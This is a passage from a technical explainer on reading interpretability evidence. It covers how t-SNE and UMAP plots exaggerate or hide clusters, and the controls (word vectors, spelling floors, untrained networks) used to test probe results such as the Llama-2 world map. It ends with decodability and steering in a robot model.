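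If a point had equal affinity to 30 others and none to the rest, its perplexity would be 30, so the perplexity setting is roughly the number of neighbours taken into account for each point. σᵢ is small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones, which is one reason a t-SNE plot shows little about how dense a cluster is.

The algorithm then combines the two affinities for each pair among the n points:

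pᵢⱼ = (p(j | i) + p(i | j)) / 2n

The plotted points yᵢ have affinities too, but these follow a different curve:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ_{k≠l} (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

This curve falls more slowly than a bell curve. At a distance of 3, a bell curve of width 1 has fallen to 0.011 of its peak, while the plot's curve is still at 0.1 of its peak and does not reach 0.011 until a distance of about 9.4. Moderately distant points therefore get more room in the plot, which keeps points from crowding into the middle.

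Finally, the algorithm moves the plotted points to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two sets of affinities differ:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

This formula heavily penalises separating neighbours. A pair with p = 0.01 and q = 0.001 adds 0.023 to the sum, using natural logarithms. If the two values are swapped, the pair contributes −0.002. Placing points that are not neighbours close together is penalised only indirectly, because the q values must sum to 1 and less is left for real neighbours. The search proceeds in small steps and stops at an arrangement that no small change improves. Many such arrangements can exist, so different starting positions can produce different plots.

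UMAP is similar. It links each point to its nearest neighbours in the full space, then pulls linked points together and pushes all points apart. De Bodt and colleagues place both methods on a single scale of attraction and repulsion, and consider other differences, such as how the links are weighted, minor.

### How nearly equal distances can produce sharp clusters

The silhouette score is a common measure of how separate clusters are. For one point, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. Its score is

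s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score for a dataset is the average over all points. It is close to 1 when clusters are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when they are barely separate.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2026), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, give an example in which t-SNE draws two distinct clusters from points that are all nearly the same distance apart. They also prove that every clustered dataset has an "impostor" whose silhouette score is an arbitrarily small fraction of the original's, and that t-SNE has exactly the same set of possible plots for both datasets at every perplexity. A plot with a perfect score of 1 can therefore come from data whose score is barely above 0.

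The reason is visible in the formula for p(j | i). Suppose every squared distance d² grows by the same constant C. Each exponential then becomes

exp(−(d² + C) / 2σᵢ²) = exp(−C / 2σᵢ²) × exp(−d² / 2σᵢ²)

The first factor appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The affinities stay the same, and so does the width σᵢ that gives the chosen perplexity. The rest of the algorithm uses nothing but the affinities, so it cannot detect the change. Take a point with two neighbours, σᵢ = 2 and C = 100:

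| | Original | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distances | 1 and 9 | 101 and 109 |
| Distances | 1 and 3 | 10.05 and 10.44 |
| Ratio of distances | 3 | about 1.04 |
| Affinities | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.73 and 0.27 |

In the original data, one neighbour is three times as far away as the other, while in the shifted data they are almost equally far away. t-SNE treats the two cases alike. Bergam and colleagues note that John Lee and Michel Verleysen studied this property earlier.

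Real points can have such distances if there are enough dimensions. Moving each point √(C/2) along a new axis of its own adds C/2 + C/2 = C to every squared distance between two points. Independent noise in many dimensions also adds about the same amount to every squared distance.

Ignoring a constant shift can also mean ignoring noise, as Bergam and colleagues acknowledge, which makes the result less damning than it first appears. Suppose two groups lie in 1,000 dimensions, with noise of standard deviation 1 in each dimension, and their centres are 10 apart. Typical distances are √2000 ≈ 44.7 within a group and √2100 ≈ 45.8 between groups, so the silhouette score is only about 0.02. Yet along the line through the two centres, the groups are ten standard deviations apart and almost never overlap. A t-SNE plot with two clusters would correctly show two groups but would greatly exaggerate the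 gap relative to their spread. The impostor datasets also preserve the order of every point's neighbours from nearest to farthest. The proof rules out judging the *strength* of a clustering from the plot.

### Unstable plots and missing outliers

The second theorem is more worrying for anyone who wants to know whether clusters exist at all. Bergam and colleagues proved that any two plots t-SNE can produce with the same number of points, however different, can come from two datasets whose corresponding squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. To demonstrate this, they started with 200 points that were all equally far apart and changed the distances by about 1%, which produced very different pictures.

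Data from language models can fall into this risky range. De Bodt and colleagues plotted 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, which a language model had turned into vectors of 768 numbers each. The distances between these vectors were mostly similar, so small differences in distance determined the layout. The clusters in the plots may be real, but the plots cannot show whether those differences were meaningful.

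A plot can just as easily hide clusters that exist in the data. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE separated correctly, and then added one point at the overall mean. t-SNE then merged the two clusters, because in so many dimensions the new point was the nearest neighbour of most of the others. Adding 220 such points to a dataset of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics halved the plot's silhouette score. These were deliberate attacks, but t-SNE can also miss clusters in data that nobody has tampered with. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) describes well-clustered datasets that t-SNE failed to show as clusters under any of the settings tried.

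Another theorem limits how far t-SNE can place an outlier from the other points. In a large dataset, the gap can be at most about 3.3 times the width of the region the other points cover (or 3.3 units, if that region is less than one unit wide), however extreme the outlier is in the data. This is because each point's affinities sum to 1, so even a very remote point has neighbours that pull on it. In practice the gaps were far smaller. When Bergam and colleagues plotted 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records in with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart.

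t-SNE can distort even data that is already two-dimensional. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, drew 500 two-dimensional points from two overlapping groups, and t-SNE plotted them as separate clusters. The researchers then calculated where an additional point would be plotted as it moved in a straight line from the centre of one group to the centre of the other. Between 47% and 48% of the way along, its plotted position jumped from one cluster to the other. At a perplexity of 5, the plot also showed many small clusters that were not in the data.

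They found the same effect in the activations of an image classifier. For some images, the network divided its probability among several classes, but t-SNE placed these images inside well-separated clusters. A tidy plot of a network's classes may therefore hide which inputs the network is least certain about.

UMAP has mostly the same problems. In experiments by Bergam and colleagues, it drew similar clusters for a set of single-cell data and its impostor, though in different positions, and it was as unstable as t-SNE when all distances were nearly equal. Adding a single point distorted the plot less than it did with t-SNE. Nobody has yet proved comparable theorems for UMAP, so these results are only experimental. Reducing the data with PCA before running t-SNE, as is common, removes the exact cancellation, but the researchers still found datasets with similar plots and very different degrees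 of clustering.

### The case for using these plots

Verma's talk *Perils of Using t-SNE (and friends)* lists three proofs that support t-SNE. The earliest, from 2017, applies only to data with an unrealistically large number of clusters. A later one shows that points in a well-separated cluster draw together in the plot, and the third, by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, shows that such clusters also stay apart. So if the data contain clear enough clusters, t-SNE will show them.

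The implication runs only from clusters in the data to clusters in the plot. How strongly a clustered plot supports real clusters also depends on how often data without clusters would produce such a plot. Bergam and colleagues prove that this can happen, but they use specially constructed datasets, so their theorems do not give a rate for ordinary activations. Verma calls t-SNE "remarkably effective" at showing cluster structure and considers it and UMAP arguably the best methods available. Verma also cites a proof that every method of drawing data in two dimensions must misrepresent neighbourhoods in almost all datasets, so no replacement can be perfect.

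Exploring data with plots, as de Bodt and colleagues recommend, has led to discoveries. Their own plots revealed clusters of retracted papers among scientific abstracts and a common precursor of two cell types. Plots can also reveal duplicated samples and wrong labels. De Bodt and colleagues point out that critics rarely object to clustering algorithms, although these also involve subjective choices and arguably distort the data more, because they reduce each point to a category.

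In the Wikipedia example from de Bodt and colleagues, the PCA plot was a blur, with under 7% of the variance in its first two components, while t-SNE and UMAP showed recognisable topics such as video games and mathematics. The colours in those plots come from clustering the UMAP plot itself, which de Bodt and colleagues use only as annotation, so they add no independent support. But the paragraphs in each cluster did share a topic, which a reader can check against the text.

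### How people misread them

Many researchers use the plots for more than exploration. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviews 136 papers on visual tools for data analysis. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP in 31, and over 40% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. By the reviewers' criteria, both methods suit finding neighbours, clusters and outliers. Neither suits comparing distances, densities or the separation between classes, but papers often used them for this. The reviewers also judged about half the uses of PCA inappropriate.

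To find the causes, Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers who use such plots. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a plot that was easy to interpret or visually pleasing, and four of the 12 had done so without understanding what the settings did. Three chose UMAP because they expected reviewers to object to anything less familiar. Eight specialists in these methods offered further explanations, including that good software is easier to find for t-SNE and UMAP than for the alternatives, and that people may prefer pictures with well-separated clusters.

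There were few interviews, and the reviewers judged papers mainly by their choice of method, because hardly any papers reported their settings. The sample is also weak evidence of how often interpretability papers make these mistakes. Habits vary by field. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that PCA was far more common than t-SNE or UMAP in biology, chemistry, physics and business, and that researchers used projections to confirm hypotheses as well as to explore.

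Jeon and colleagues appear to contradict Bergam and colleagues on outliers, relying on a user study in which people identified outliers best with t-SNE and UMAP. But the two groups use the word somewhat differently. Jeon and colleagues include points whose membership of a cluster is doubtful, whereas Bergam and colleagues' theorem concerns points far from all others. A t-SNE plot may help identify the first kind, but the absence of isolated points in it does not show that the data have no extreme outliers.

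Taken together, the guidance from de Bodt and colleagues, the Jeon review and the theorems supports the following readings:

| Seen in the plot | If it is a PCA plot | If it is a t-SNE or UMAP plot |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups lie apart | They are at least that far apart in the full space | They may be distinct groups, but the gap may be exaggerated |
| Two groups overlap | They may separate along another component | They may still be separable in the full space |
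| One cluster is close to another | They are close along the plotted directions | No reliable conclusion |
| One cluster is wider than another | It varies more along the plotted directions | No reliable conclusion |
| A point's position on an axis | Its value along that component | No meaning, since the plot can be rotated freely |

De Bodt and colleagues also advise against running further analysis, such as clustering or regression, on two-dimensional coordinates, because the results will reflect the distortions as well as the data. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) recommends experimentally testing anything learned from a UMAP plot.

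### Checks on a suspicious cluster

The most direct check is to measure distances between the original vectors. If the average distance within an apparent cluster is much smaller than the distance to the next cluster, the separation is real. If the two distances are nearly equal, the plot has exaggerated the separation, but the groups may still be distinct, as in the example with 1,000 dimensions.

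Splitting the data can settle many of these cases. A researcher uses half the inputs to identify two clusters and find the direction in the full space that best separates them, then projects the other half onto that direction. Two humps with a gap between them indicate that the separation is in the activations, though it might still come from word statistics in the inputs. A single broad hump suggests that the plot split a continuous spread in two, or that the boundary between the groups is curved. The second half is needed because, in 99 or more dimensions, a linear rule can separate 100 points under almost any labelling.

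Another test is to run the same plotting procedure on data with no clusters. Shuffling each unit's activations across inputs, separately for each unit, keeps that unit's values but destroys the relationships between units. If the shuffled data produce equally convincing clusters, the original plot is poor evidence that the activations are clustered.

Comparing methods and settings also helps, provided the methods differ enough. Agreement between t-SNE and UMAP is weak evidence that a structure is real because the two share many faults, so it is better to compare either one with PCA, including components beyond the first two. For t-SNE, Liu and colleagues developed a score that rises where the plot is breaking into false fragments. They recommend plotting this score against perplexity and choosing a perplexity at or above the point where the curve levels off. A researcher can also change the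 starting positions or leave out a few points and see which clusters remain.

Two numbers help readers judge how far to trust a plot. One is the share of each point's ten nearest neighbours in the full space that are still among its ten nearest in the plot. The other is the correlation between distances in the full space and distances in the plot. When de Bodt and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets, t-SNE did best on the first measure, and PCA and multidimensional scaling (which tries to preserve all distances) did best on the second. Readers who have only the published figure can look for these numbers, the percentage of variance a PCA plot captures, and which other settings the researchers tried.

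## Whether the structure comes from what the network learned to do

Structure that passes these checks is really in the activations, but the network may have done little to create it. A place's name, and the words that usually appear around it, often give some indication of where it is. A layer that only passed this information along could produce an orderly map. Researchers test for this with controls, most thoroughly in the case of a map of the world.

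### The world map recovered from Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, asked whether language models learn only "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or something closer to a model of the world. They tried to extract a literal map of the world from Llama-2, a family of openly available models from Meta with 7 to 70 billion weights. They ran the names of 39,585 places, such as Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea, through the models, recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name, and trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from it.

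If A holds the activations, one row per place, and Y holds the true coordinates, the probe is the matrix W that minimises

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The λ term keeps the entries of W small, which limits how much the probe can memorise. Multiplying the activations for a place outside the training set by W gives its predicted position. Plotted together, these predictions form a recognisable map of the world.

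The researchers fitted the axes of this map to the real coordinates, unlike the axes of a PCA plot. The continents appear in the right places partly because the probe learned the positions of thousands of other places from its training labels. The map shows that location is linearly decodable.

Gurnee and Tegmark scored their probes by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

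R² is 1 for a perfect probe, 0 for one that does no better than always guessing the average, and negative for one that does worse. For places around the world, R² rose from 0.88 in the smallest model to 0.91 in the largest. Probes for the year a historical figure died scored 0.79 to 0.84, but those for locations within New York City scored only 0.22 to 0.36. Nonlinear probes scored barely higher. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models have "basic ingredients of a world model".

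In *muddles about models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had little doubt about the results but rejected the conclusion, arguing that correlations are not causal, semantic models. Gurnee and Tegmark had themselves raised a more specific worry. Suppose a model has a separate direction for each country, active only for places in that country. A probe could multiply each direction by the country's average latitude and add up the results. Every place would then land at the centre of its country, and the map would look roughly right. But the model would represent only which country a place is in, and the countries' locations would come from the probe.

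Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving out one country at a time when training the probe. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so random guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, the error for places in the missing country rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to put the country in the right direction from the middle of the map but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model represents position, because a hierarchy of regional features that ignores national borders could produce the same result. When they left out boroughs of New York City, the error rose from 0.26 to 0.43, which is close to random guessing.

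### The same analysis with fixed word vectors

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the analysis on the same places with fixed word vectors instead of activations. A fixed word vector summarises which words tend to appear near a given word. An algorithm computes it once from a large body of text, and it stays the same in every sentence. Barenholtz represented "Caspian Sea" by the average of the vectors for its two words, so no network processed the name.

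The three sets of word vectors tested gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for Llama-2. For year of death, they gave 0.42 to 0.57, compared with 0.79 to 0.84. Word associations alone were therefore enough to recover a rough version of the map.

To see which associations mattered, Barenholtz looked for common words whose vectors resemble those for the names of places far to the east, west, north or south. British spellings such as *organising* and *centred* were closer to eastern places, and American universities such as *purdue* were closer to western ones. *Dengue* and *madagascar* were closer to southern places. The words closer to northern places included *theorem* and *xerox*, which Barenholtz does not try to interpret.

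Averaging word vectors is a weak baseline, partly because it cannot separate two places that share a name. Barenholtz therefore also tried entity vectors, which give each Wikipedia article a vector of its own, based on the words around links to the article and on the articles it is linked with. This table covers only the places that have one:

| Representation | R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error | Correlation within countries (latitude / longitude) |
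|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 |

The entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, on R². On year of death, the entity vectors score 0.80, which is statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2-7B's 0.82. But Pythia's median error on places is half that of the entity vectors. Since the overall squared errors are about equal, Pythia must place most names more accurately and make large errors on a few.

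The entity vectors also have an unfair advantage. They are already matched to the right article, whereas a language model has to work out which place a name refers to. They also come from Wikipedia, which supplied the list of places. Barenholtz presents them as an existence proof that fixed associations are enough to reproduce most of the probe's performance once it is clear which place a name means.

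### Countries or coordinates

A high R² on this dataset is weak evidence that a model represents geography within countries. Always guessing the average position of the training places in the same country would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any Llama-2 model. When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama-2-7B's predictions with the average prediction for the place's country, which removed all detail within countries, its R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 or more.

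The last column of the table isolates that detail. Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predictions and the true coordinates, then correlated what was left. Knowing only the country would give a correlation of 0. Llama-2-7B does best, but even its correlations are low for a supposed map.

Another of Barenholtz's results is more favourable to the language model. He removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear rule could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on the remainder. The correlations within countries reached 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Fitting the original probe to get the countries right had probably reduced its accuracy within them. When he also removed whatever averaged word vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 therefore holds much local geography that averaged word vectors do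 not supply, though the richer entity vectors might account for more of it.

Barenholtz also left whole continents out of the probes' training data, and every representation failed. Llama-2-7B scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, worse than guessing the average. This is a harsh test, since a probe trained without the Americas must extrapolate to longitudes far from any in its training data. But if the model's own axes were close to latitude and longitude, a linear probe ought to extrapolate along them. For time, however, Llama-2-7B scored 0.19 and Pythia 0.11 with whole periods of history left out, while all the fixed vectors scored below zero.

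The language models still outperform the baseline in precision, local ordering and extrapolation to unseen periods. Barenholtz tested no model larger than Llama-2-7B, and larger models may do even better.

### Emotions and pain

The researchers have not released the stories from the Claude Sonnet 4.5 emotion study, so Barenholtz used 709 stories that a different model had written to the same instructions. The instructions forbid naming the emotion, but the stories can still contain other words associated with it. Using averaged word vectors, he identified the right emotion out of twelve 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing.

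He ran a similar comparison on a "pain axis" that other researchers had reported in 25 language models. He measured the probability that a random sentence about pain scores higher on the axis than a random control sentence. This was 0.85 to 0.88 for word vectors and 0.91 to 1.00 for the language models. The gap was wider when the comparison sentences described intense positive experiences. The probability for word vectors was then only 0.66 to 0.71, while the axis in every language model separated the two kinds of sentence.

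The baseline of averaged word vectors cannot be used to assess the Tylenol example, because the wording hardly changes. It also cannot be used to assess steering experiments, because a fixed vector has no behaviour to observe.

### Why word statistics produce circles and maps

It may seem odd that counting which words occur together should yield geometry at all. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why it does. They start from a table of how often each pair of words occurs close together, compared with what chance would produce:

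M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

P_ij is the probability of finding words i and j together, and P_i and P_j are the probabilities of each word separately. M_ij is positive for words that occur together more often than they would by chance.

Common word-vector algorithms in effect break this table into its eigenvectors. An eigenvector of a table is a list of numbers that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the table, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the list grows or shrinks. Each word's coordinates are its entries in the leading eigenvectors, scaled by the square roots of the eigenvalues. Anyone who knows the table can therefore work out the shape of the word vectors.

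For some families of words, M_ij depends almost entirely on how far apart the two words are in time or space. January and February, for instance, occur together about as often as November and December. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry and prove that it produces circles and other wave-like shapes.

Four seasons are enough to show how. Suppose each season has similarity 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours and 0.2 with its opposite:

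| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each row is the previous row shifted one place to the right. The eigenvectors of any table with this property are waves:

| Eigenvector (winter, spring, summer, autumn) | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.2 |
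| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2 |

The eigenvector with eigenvalue 2.2 gives all four seasons the same number. PCA begins by centring the data, meaning that it subtracts the average, and this removes that eigenvector. The two with eigenvalue 0.8 then become the axes of the plot. Scaling each to length 1 and multiplying by √0.8 gives

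winter (0.63, 0), spring (0, 0.63), summer (−0.63, 0), autumn (0, −0.63)

The seasons are evenly spaced on a circle in calendar order, and the plot accounts for 1.6/1.8 = 89% of the variance. The last eigenvector raises winter and summer by 0.22 and lowers spring and autumn by the same amount, which bends the ring into a saddle.

This calculation involved no network and no calendar task. The circle comes from the equal spacing of the similarities, and its order comes from neighbouring seasons being more alike than opposite ones. Swapping the values 0.5 and 0.2 would change the eigenvalues to 1.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.1. The main axis of the plot would then put winter and summer at one end and spring and autumn at the other.

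Years form open curves and places form open sheets, because neither wraps around as the seasons do. If the names of two American states occur together more often the closer the states are, the leading components vary slowly across the country. A slow enough wave rises steadily from one side of the map to the other, so it approximates a coordinate, and adding faster waves corrects the error. A linear probe can therefore recover latitude and longitude. Karkada and colleagues compared the components predicted from distance alone with those of word vectors and of the language model Gemma 2 2B, and found good agreement for the 48 contiguous states. The curve of word vectors for years has kinks at the two world wars, which appear in so many Wikipedia articles that they disturb the symmetry.

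Karkada and colleagues erased the entries in the table that count how often months occur together, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. Indirect links through other seasonal words are enough to produce the circle. For example, *ski* occurs more with December than with August. Ten strongly seasonal words restored the order, whereas the number words from *one* to *seventeen* did not.

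Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the theory to other kinds of symmetry. They first checked the assumption using month names in a Wikipedia sample, where the gap between two months accounted for 87% of the variation in M. For major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales, the layout they predicted from musical symmetries matched the chord vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, and the activations of a language model trained on chord sequences at 0.91. Their vectors for stars and other celestial objects, computed from four astronomy books, matched positions in the sky much less closely, at 0.55.

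These proofs apply to word-vector algorithms. For language models, the evidence is that the shapes match, though not completely. The fixed vector for *May* mixes the month with the verb, so Karkada and colleagues had to leave it out when computing the axes for the word vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, when the prompt makes clear that *May* is a month, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer, so some of the circular shape comes from the network's processing.

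### Untrained networks

Researchers can use fixed word vectors to see how much of a structure can come from word associations, and an untrained network to see how much can come from the inputs, the architecture and the analysis.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a copy of BERT with random weights. Several principal components of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

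Some of those correlations may be flukes, since about one test in twenty will pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. But the probe probably succeeds because even a network with random weights produces different activations for different words, so the probe can learn which activations accompany praise.

Méloux and colleagues propose running the same analysis on B randomised networks and computing

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

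A small p means that random networks rarely do as well as the trained one. The test was applied to probes on trained BERT, with B = 20. For sentiment, probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random networks.

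BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, despite the sentiment result. Its lead over the random networks grew in the later layers. Also, with only 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, and a single random network that matches the trained one raises p to 0.095. Using more random networks would give a more precise p-value.

In a test on world places, Méloux and colleagues measured what the layers of a small model, Pythia-160M, add to the vectors they receive. They kept the trained token vectors and randomised only the layers above them. At first the trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, but by the end they were clearly ahead. Barenholtz found something similar in Llama-2-7B. Averaging the model's initial token vectors over a name gave an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as fixed word vectors. The best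 layer gave 0.88 for both, so most of the gain over fixed word vectors came from processing in the network's layers.

Méloux and colleagues call outperforming an untrained network a very low bar. That is true for the world map, because a trained model could do it just by learning the word associations that fixed word vectors already contain.

### Floors and headroom

Each of these controls gives a number to compare with the probe's score. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, puts the comparison on a common scale. The floor is the best score achievable from a simple description of the input, and the ceiling is the best achievable from the whole input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

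U = (probe's R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg gives an example from a network that models gene activity in cells. A probe scored 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. The floors were 0.60 and 0.13, so the probe recovered 57% of the headroom on the first dataset and 52% on the second. These percentages are much closer than the raw scores.

For the Llama-2 probes, Garg computed the floor from spelling, using counts of every run of two to four characters in a name. The true ceiling is unknown, so he set it to 1. The figures in brackets are the shares of headroom recovered:

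| What the probe predicts | Spelling floor | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 (70%) | 0.91 (77%) |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 (63%) | 0.86 (75%) |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 (−17%) | 0.36 (4%) |
| Year of death | 0.60 | 0.79 (46%) | 0.83 (58%) |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 (75%) | 0.89 (86%) |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 (21%) | 0.75 (54%) |

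Spelling alone predicts the locations of world places slightly better than any of the averaged word vectors did. The probes still close most of the gap between the spelling score and a perfect one, so the world map does not come just from the letters in the names. The New York result gives no clear evidence of a map beyond the names, because the largest model's score is within the margin of error of the spelling score. Names there often contain boroughs and numbers, and the largest model may outscore the smaller ones because it makes better use of these clues. Gurnee and Tegmark had read that improvement as a sign that language models might eventually form detailed maps of individual cities.

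These percentages are approximate. The true ceiling may be below 1, which would raise them, and a better reading of the spelling would lower them by raising the floor. They also depend on the baseline. If the floor is the entity vectors' 0.79, the same formula gives Llama-2-7B about half of the headroom instead of 70%. That stretches Garg's definition, because entity vectors contain knowledge from Wikipedia that is not in the name, but it shows why a share of headroom is hard to interpret unless the researcher states the baseline.

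Comparing a probe with a baseline can also strengthen a claim. One well-known set of probes detects whether a statement is true. On statements that compare two numbers, wording alone predicts the answer with 97% to 99% accuracy, so a probe's success on them is weak evidence that it detects truth. But when Garg trained the wording baseline on those statements and tested it on statements about Spanish–English translation, its accuracy fell to 49%, while the published probes reached 97%.

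A network trained on the board game Othello gave a similarly mixed result. Moves in Othello flip discs already on the board, but Garg's baseline recorded only who had placed each disc and ignored the flips. It labelled squares as black, white or empty with 80% accuracy, compared with 74% for a linear probe on the network's activations. When the labels were instead "mine", "theirs" and "empty" from the point of view of the player to move, the probe reached 99% and the baseline 81%. The activations therefore contain the effects of the flips, although the probe did not show this with the first set of labels.

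### What each control rules out

| Control | Explanation that fails if the trained network does clearly better | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | The inputs, architecture and analysis are enough | The network learned only word associations |
| Spelling of the name | The probe reads the answer from the letters | The words in the name carry the answer through their associations |
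| Averaged word vectors | Fixed associations of the words in the name are enough | The network identifies the place and recalls its associations |
| Entity vectors | Fixed associations of the place, as learned from Wikipedia, are enough | Richer associations from more text would be enough |
| Trained token vectors with randomised layers | The token vectors already contain all of the structure | The trained layers add only a finer sorting into groups |
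| Countries or periods left out of training | The probe memorised a position for each group | The network has regional features that cross the groups' borders |

The world map in Llama-2 passes the first three tests easily. It passes the fourth for places but not for year of death. On the last test, it has some success with single countries and periods but fails on continents. The evidence suggests that Llama-2 has learned a good deal about where places are, mostly at the level of countries, but does not show that the model stores anything like coordinates.

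### A statistical origin does not mean the structure is unused

A map can show information that the network uses even when a control reproduces the map, because the control tests only where the information came from. In the toy network with the rule y = h₁, the unit h₁ only copies an input, so a plot of the raw inputs would reproduce the map of the hidden layer exactly. That match would suggest that the network had contributed nothing, but h₁ produces the output.

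Training gives some reason to expect a language model to use the shapes in its representations, because knowing which words go together helps it predict the next one. Karkada and colleagues, who trace these shapes to word statistics, say the shapes matter because models exploit them in their computations. But separate evidence is needed to show whether a model calculates with the circle of months.

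Gurnee and Tegmark offer some direct evidence. They found a single unit in Llama-2-7B whose activation tracks when songs, films and books came out. They gave the model prompts saying that a famous work "was written in 19" and set the unit to different values, which changed the predicted decade for the song, the film and the book they tried. They also set a unit that tracks location to zero and listed the ten predictions that worsened most. These included "Europe" at the end of phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in".

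Ten badly affected predictions do not show that the model uses a map. The unit might respond to Europe only because of the words that tend to appear near mentions of European places. Word statistics would then fully explain why the unit responds this way, and the model would still be using the unit.

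## Whether the network uses what the map shows

A network may not use a structure even when we know where the structure came from. A researcher who says a network "represents" a property may mean that a probe can read the property from the activations, that the probe still reads it correctly after a controlled change to the input, or that changing the activations changes the output. Each claim needs its own test, and a network can pass one and fail the next.

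### Three claims about a robot's progress

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) defines the three claims for models that control robots. These models take camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction, and output movements. Its example is the height of the object named in the instruction, such as a red mug.

The height is *weakly decodable* if a probe predicts it on new inputs of the same kind as its training inputs. But if every training instruction named the red mug, the probe may have learned only to find red mugs. The height is *strongly decodable* if the same probe, without retraining, still predicts it correctly after a controlled change to the input, such as replacing "pick up the red mug" with "pick up the blue bowl". It is *steerable* if changing the activations along the probe's direction makes the robot act as though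 the object were at a different height.

For a probe whose reading is w·z + b, where z is the activation vector, the steered vector is

z̃ = z + (new value − old value) w / ‖w‖²

This shifts the reading by exactly the intended amount. For example, if w = (3, 4), then ‖w‖² = 25. To raise the reading by 0.5, the researcher adds (0.5/25) × (3, 4) = (0.06, 0.08), which changes the reading by 3 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.5. The researcher then compares the robot's actions with those it takes when the object really is at the new height.

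In the toy network with the rule y = h₁, a is weakly but not strongly decodable from h₂ when b only tends to equal a. If b always equaled a, then a would be strongly decodable from h₂, but setting h₂ would still not change the output, because y depends only on h₁.

Bhardwaj and colleagues applied the tests to π0.5, a robot model fine-tuned on ten manipulation tasks. They trained a linear probe on the first layer of the model's language component to predict the share of the task remaining, which falls from 1 to 0 as the robot works. The probe's R² was 0.95. They then changed the object in the instruction, for instance from a pear to an apple, but kept the images the same. A robot halfway through moving a pear has made no progress with the apple, so the prediction should have returned to 1. It hardly changed, probably because the probe had learned what a half-finished movement looks like.

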